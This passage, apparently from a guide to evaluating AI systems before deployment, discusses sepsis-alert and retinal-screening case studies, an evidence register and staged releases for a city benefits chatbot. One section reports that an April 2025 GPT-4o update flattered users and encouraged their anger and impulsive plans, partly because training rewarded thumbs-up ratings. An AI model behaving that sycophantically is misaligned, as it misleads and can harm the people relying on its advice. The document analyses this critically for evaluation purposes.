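The new model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour if no blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that hour with no blood count available, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of all sepsis patients there. A hospital with a slow laboratory would therefore see less benefit than the reported accuracy suggests.

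In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, by Epic's own count.

### An eye-screening system and the photographs it rejected

Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand is also a historical example, since the fieldwork took place before April 2020. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients, so results from nurses' photographs of patients' eyes could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle deliver a result in ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

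For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. It rejected photographs below a set quality, and nurses often worked quickly in poor light. More than a fifth of the images were rejected, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses also had to upload each image to a distant server, which took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse described getting through only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

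A laboratory accuracy figure covers only the photographs that the system accepts. If it rejects 21 of every 100 photographs and judges 90% of the rest correctly, it gives an immediate correct answer for about 71 of the 100.

Refusing a blurred photograph is a sensible precaution, because the blur may hide disease. But the trial's rule for refused photographs hurt patients by sending them to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed this rule during the study, without changing the model. Eye specialists then reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and decided who had to travel.

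In a later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients. The specialists who rechecked every image as a safeguard were about as accurate.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, then checked the system after some 600,000 screenings. Roughly once a quarter, the team drew about 400 images at random from all use of the system and had three eye doctors grade each one. Among gradable images from its largest partner, the system recognised 97.0% of severe cases as severe and graded the rest as moderate, which was still serious enough for referral. The researchers included Google employees, and the sample left out images on which the doctors couldn't agree, but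 few suppliers publish anything comparable.

Even so, the system rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable, while the doctors rejected only 13.1%. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would miss that older patients are more than twice as likely to need a further visit because the system could not grade their photograph.

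### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update.

| Test | What it covered | What it left uncovered |
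|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
| Hands-on checks by experts | Whether answers felt helpful and appropriate | Sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Flattery of ordinary users |
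| A/B test, which gives a few users the new version and compares results | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Whether the answers people liked were good for them |

The A/B test met nearly all the usual conditions, with real users, their own questions and the actual product. It failed because users' approval is a poor measure of the quality of advice. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. The training therefore made a good result more likely, though OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion. It suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem.

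Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good scores, launched anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

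One way to check for this kind of failure is to score a sample of outputs on a second measure that could disagree with the main one. The city could ask residents whether they liked the chatbot's answer, and have a benefits adviser separately judge whether someone who followed it would claim the right benefit. If residents give high ratings to answers that the adviser rejects, the city can't use satisfaction to measure correctness.

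### An evidence register

An evidence register is a table that lists each finding with its evidence, the conditions under which assessors gathered it, and the assumptions that connect it to real use. The invented register below adds a column for what would overturn each finding. Every finding depends on the chatbot remaining at release 2.1, so a new release would put them all in doubt.

| Finding | Evidence and conditions | Assumption | What would overturn it |
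|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets 12% of entitlement questions wrong | 120 failures in 1,000 test questions, 5–9 October; two advisers marked the answers | Residents' questions are about as hard as the test's | More than 60 failures in 400 random real ones |
| Entitlement makes up 25% of questions of the tested kinds | 600 random questions from a four-week trial in the autumn | The autumn mix is typical of the year | A share above 30% in any month |
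| Staff catch 60% of errors | 120 of 200 planted errors, at 200 drafts per person a day | Natural errors are as easy to spot, and the workload stays the same | Fewer than 100 caught in a repeat, or more than 250 drafts a day |
| 98% of questions get an answer | 500 questions sent from phones and library computers | Residents' connections are as good | More than 5% unanswered in any week |
| The chatbot quotes the right benefit amounts | A program compared 300 answers with the official rates in October | The rates and the page listing them stay the same | Any change to the rates, until somebody reruns the comparison |
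| The failure rate on appeals questions is unknown | None | None | 100 marked questions would give a first estimate |

The limit of 60 failures allows for chance variation. If the true rate is 12%, a sample of 400 should contain about 48 failures, and would contain more than 60 only about 3% of the time. The 30% limit is a judgement about consequences. If entitlement rose to 30% and the other kinds shrank in proportion, the overall failure rate would rise from 4.8% to about 5.3%, and the city might then decide to add a reviewer.

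Assessors should fill in the last column before launch, while nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Doing so also helps them spot claims that aren't findings. For example, the team will struggle to name any result that would overturn "the chatbot is suitable for vulnerable residents", and should replace it with a narrower claim. When a result overturns a finding, the assessors reopen the assessment, as they would after any other change to what it covers.

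### Releasing in stages

A city official could fairly object that most of these checks need evidence from production, which comes too late. By the time the city learns how often its staff miss errors, thousands of residents may have received wrong advice.

A staged release can test many of these assumptions. The city can start with a silent run, in which the chatbot drafts answers to real questions while staff answer them as before, without seeing the drafts. This tests the inputs, the configuration and the equipment without exposing residents to bad answers. It can't test the reviewers, because they don't review any drafts at this stage. Next the chatbot could handle 5% of questions for four weeks, then 25%, then all of them, with a written rule for stopping at each stage.

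At the 5% stage, the chatbot would draft about 1,900 answers in four weeks. With an uncaught error rate of 1.92%, about 37 residents would get wrong advice, compared with about 740 if the city had launched fully. The stage is still large enough to show that the original estimate of 0.2% was wrong. Suppose an adviser rechecks 400 random answers that staff have already approved, and the city stops the release if four or more are wrong. This rule would stop the release about 1% of the time if the error rate were 0.2%, as assumed, and about 95% of the time at the true rate of 1.92%.

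Teams can also use a stage to adjust the system to its surroundings. In London, researchers introducing an AI reader for breast screening monitored how many women it would call back for further tests and changed its threshold during the study, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. The sepsis model's thresholds of 14 and 37 show why this kind of adjustment is worth making at each new site.

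The method has serious limits, most plainly in detecting rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the city needs about 30,000 answers. If the system answers 5% of questions, collecting that many takes more than a year. At full use it takes about three weeks, and residents would then suffer roughly 50 such cases a year.

Slow harm is equally hard to see. A resident who is wrongly told in March that she can't claim may not discover the mistake until a neighbour mentions it in September, long after the last stage has ended. The early stages may also include the most confident residents and the keenest staff.

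A staged release also doesn't help if people monitor the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release to real users, and its results favoured the launch. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and it planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

The city also has to be able to stop using the chatbot. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both sepsis models side by side without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The city should keep enough advisers to answer questions without the chatbot until the last stage ends, although this delays the savings that probably justified the project.

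If a harm is irreversible and too rare to show up in a small stage, the city needs a safeguard that works even when nobody notices a failure. For example, it could send every question that mentions an eviction date straight to an adviser.
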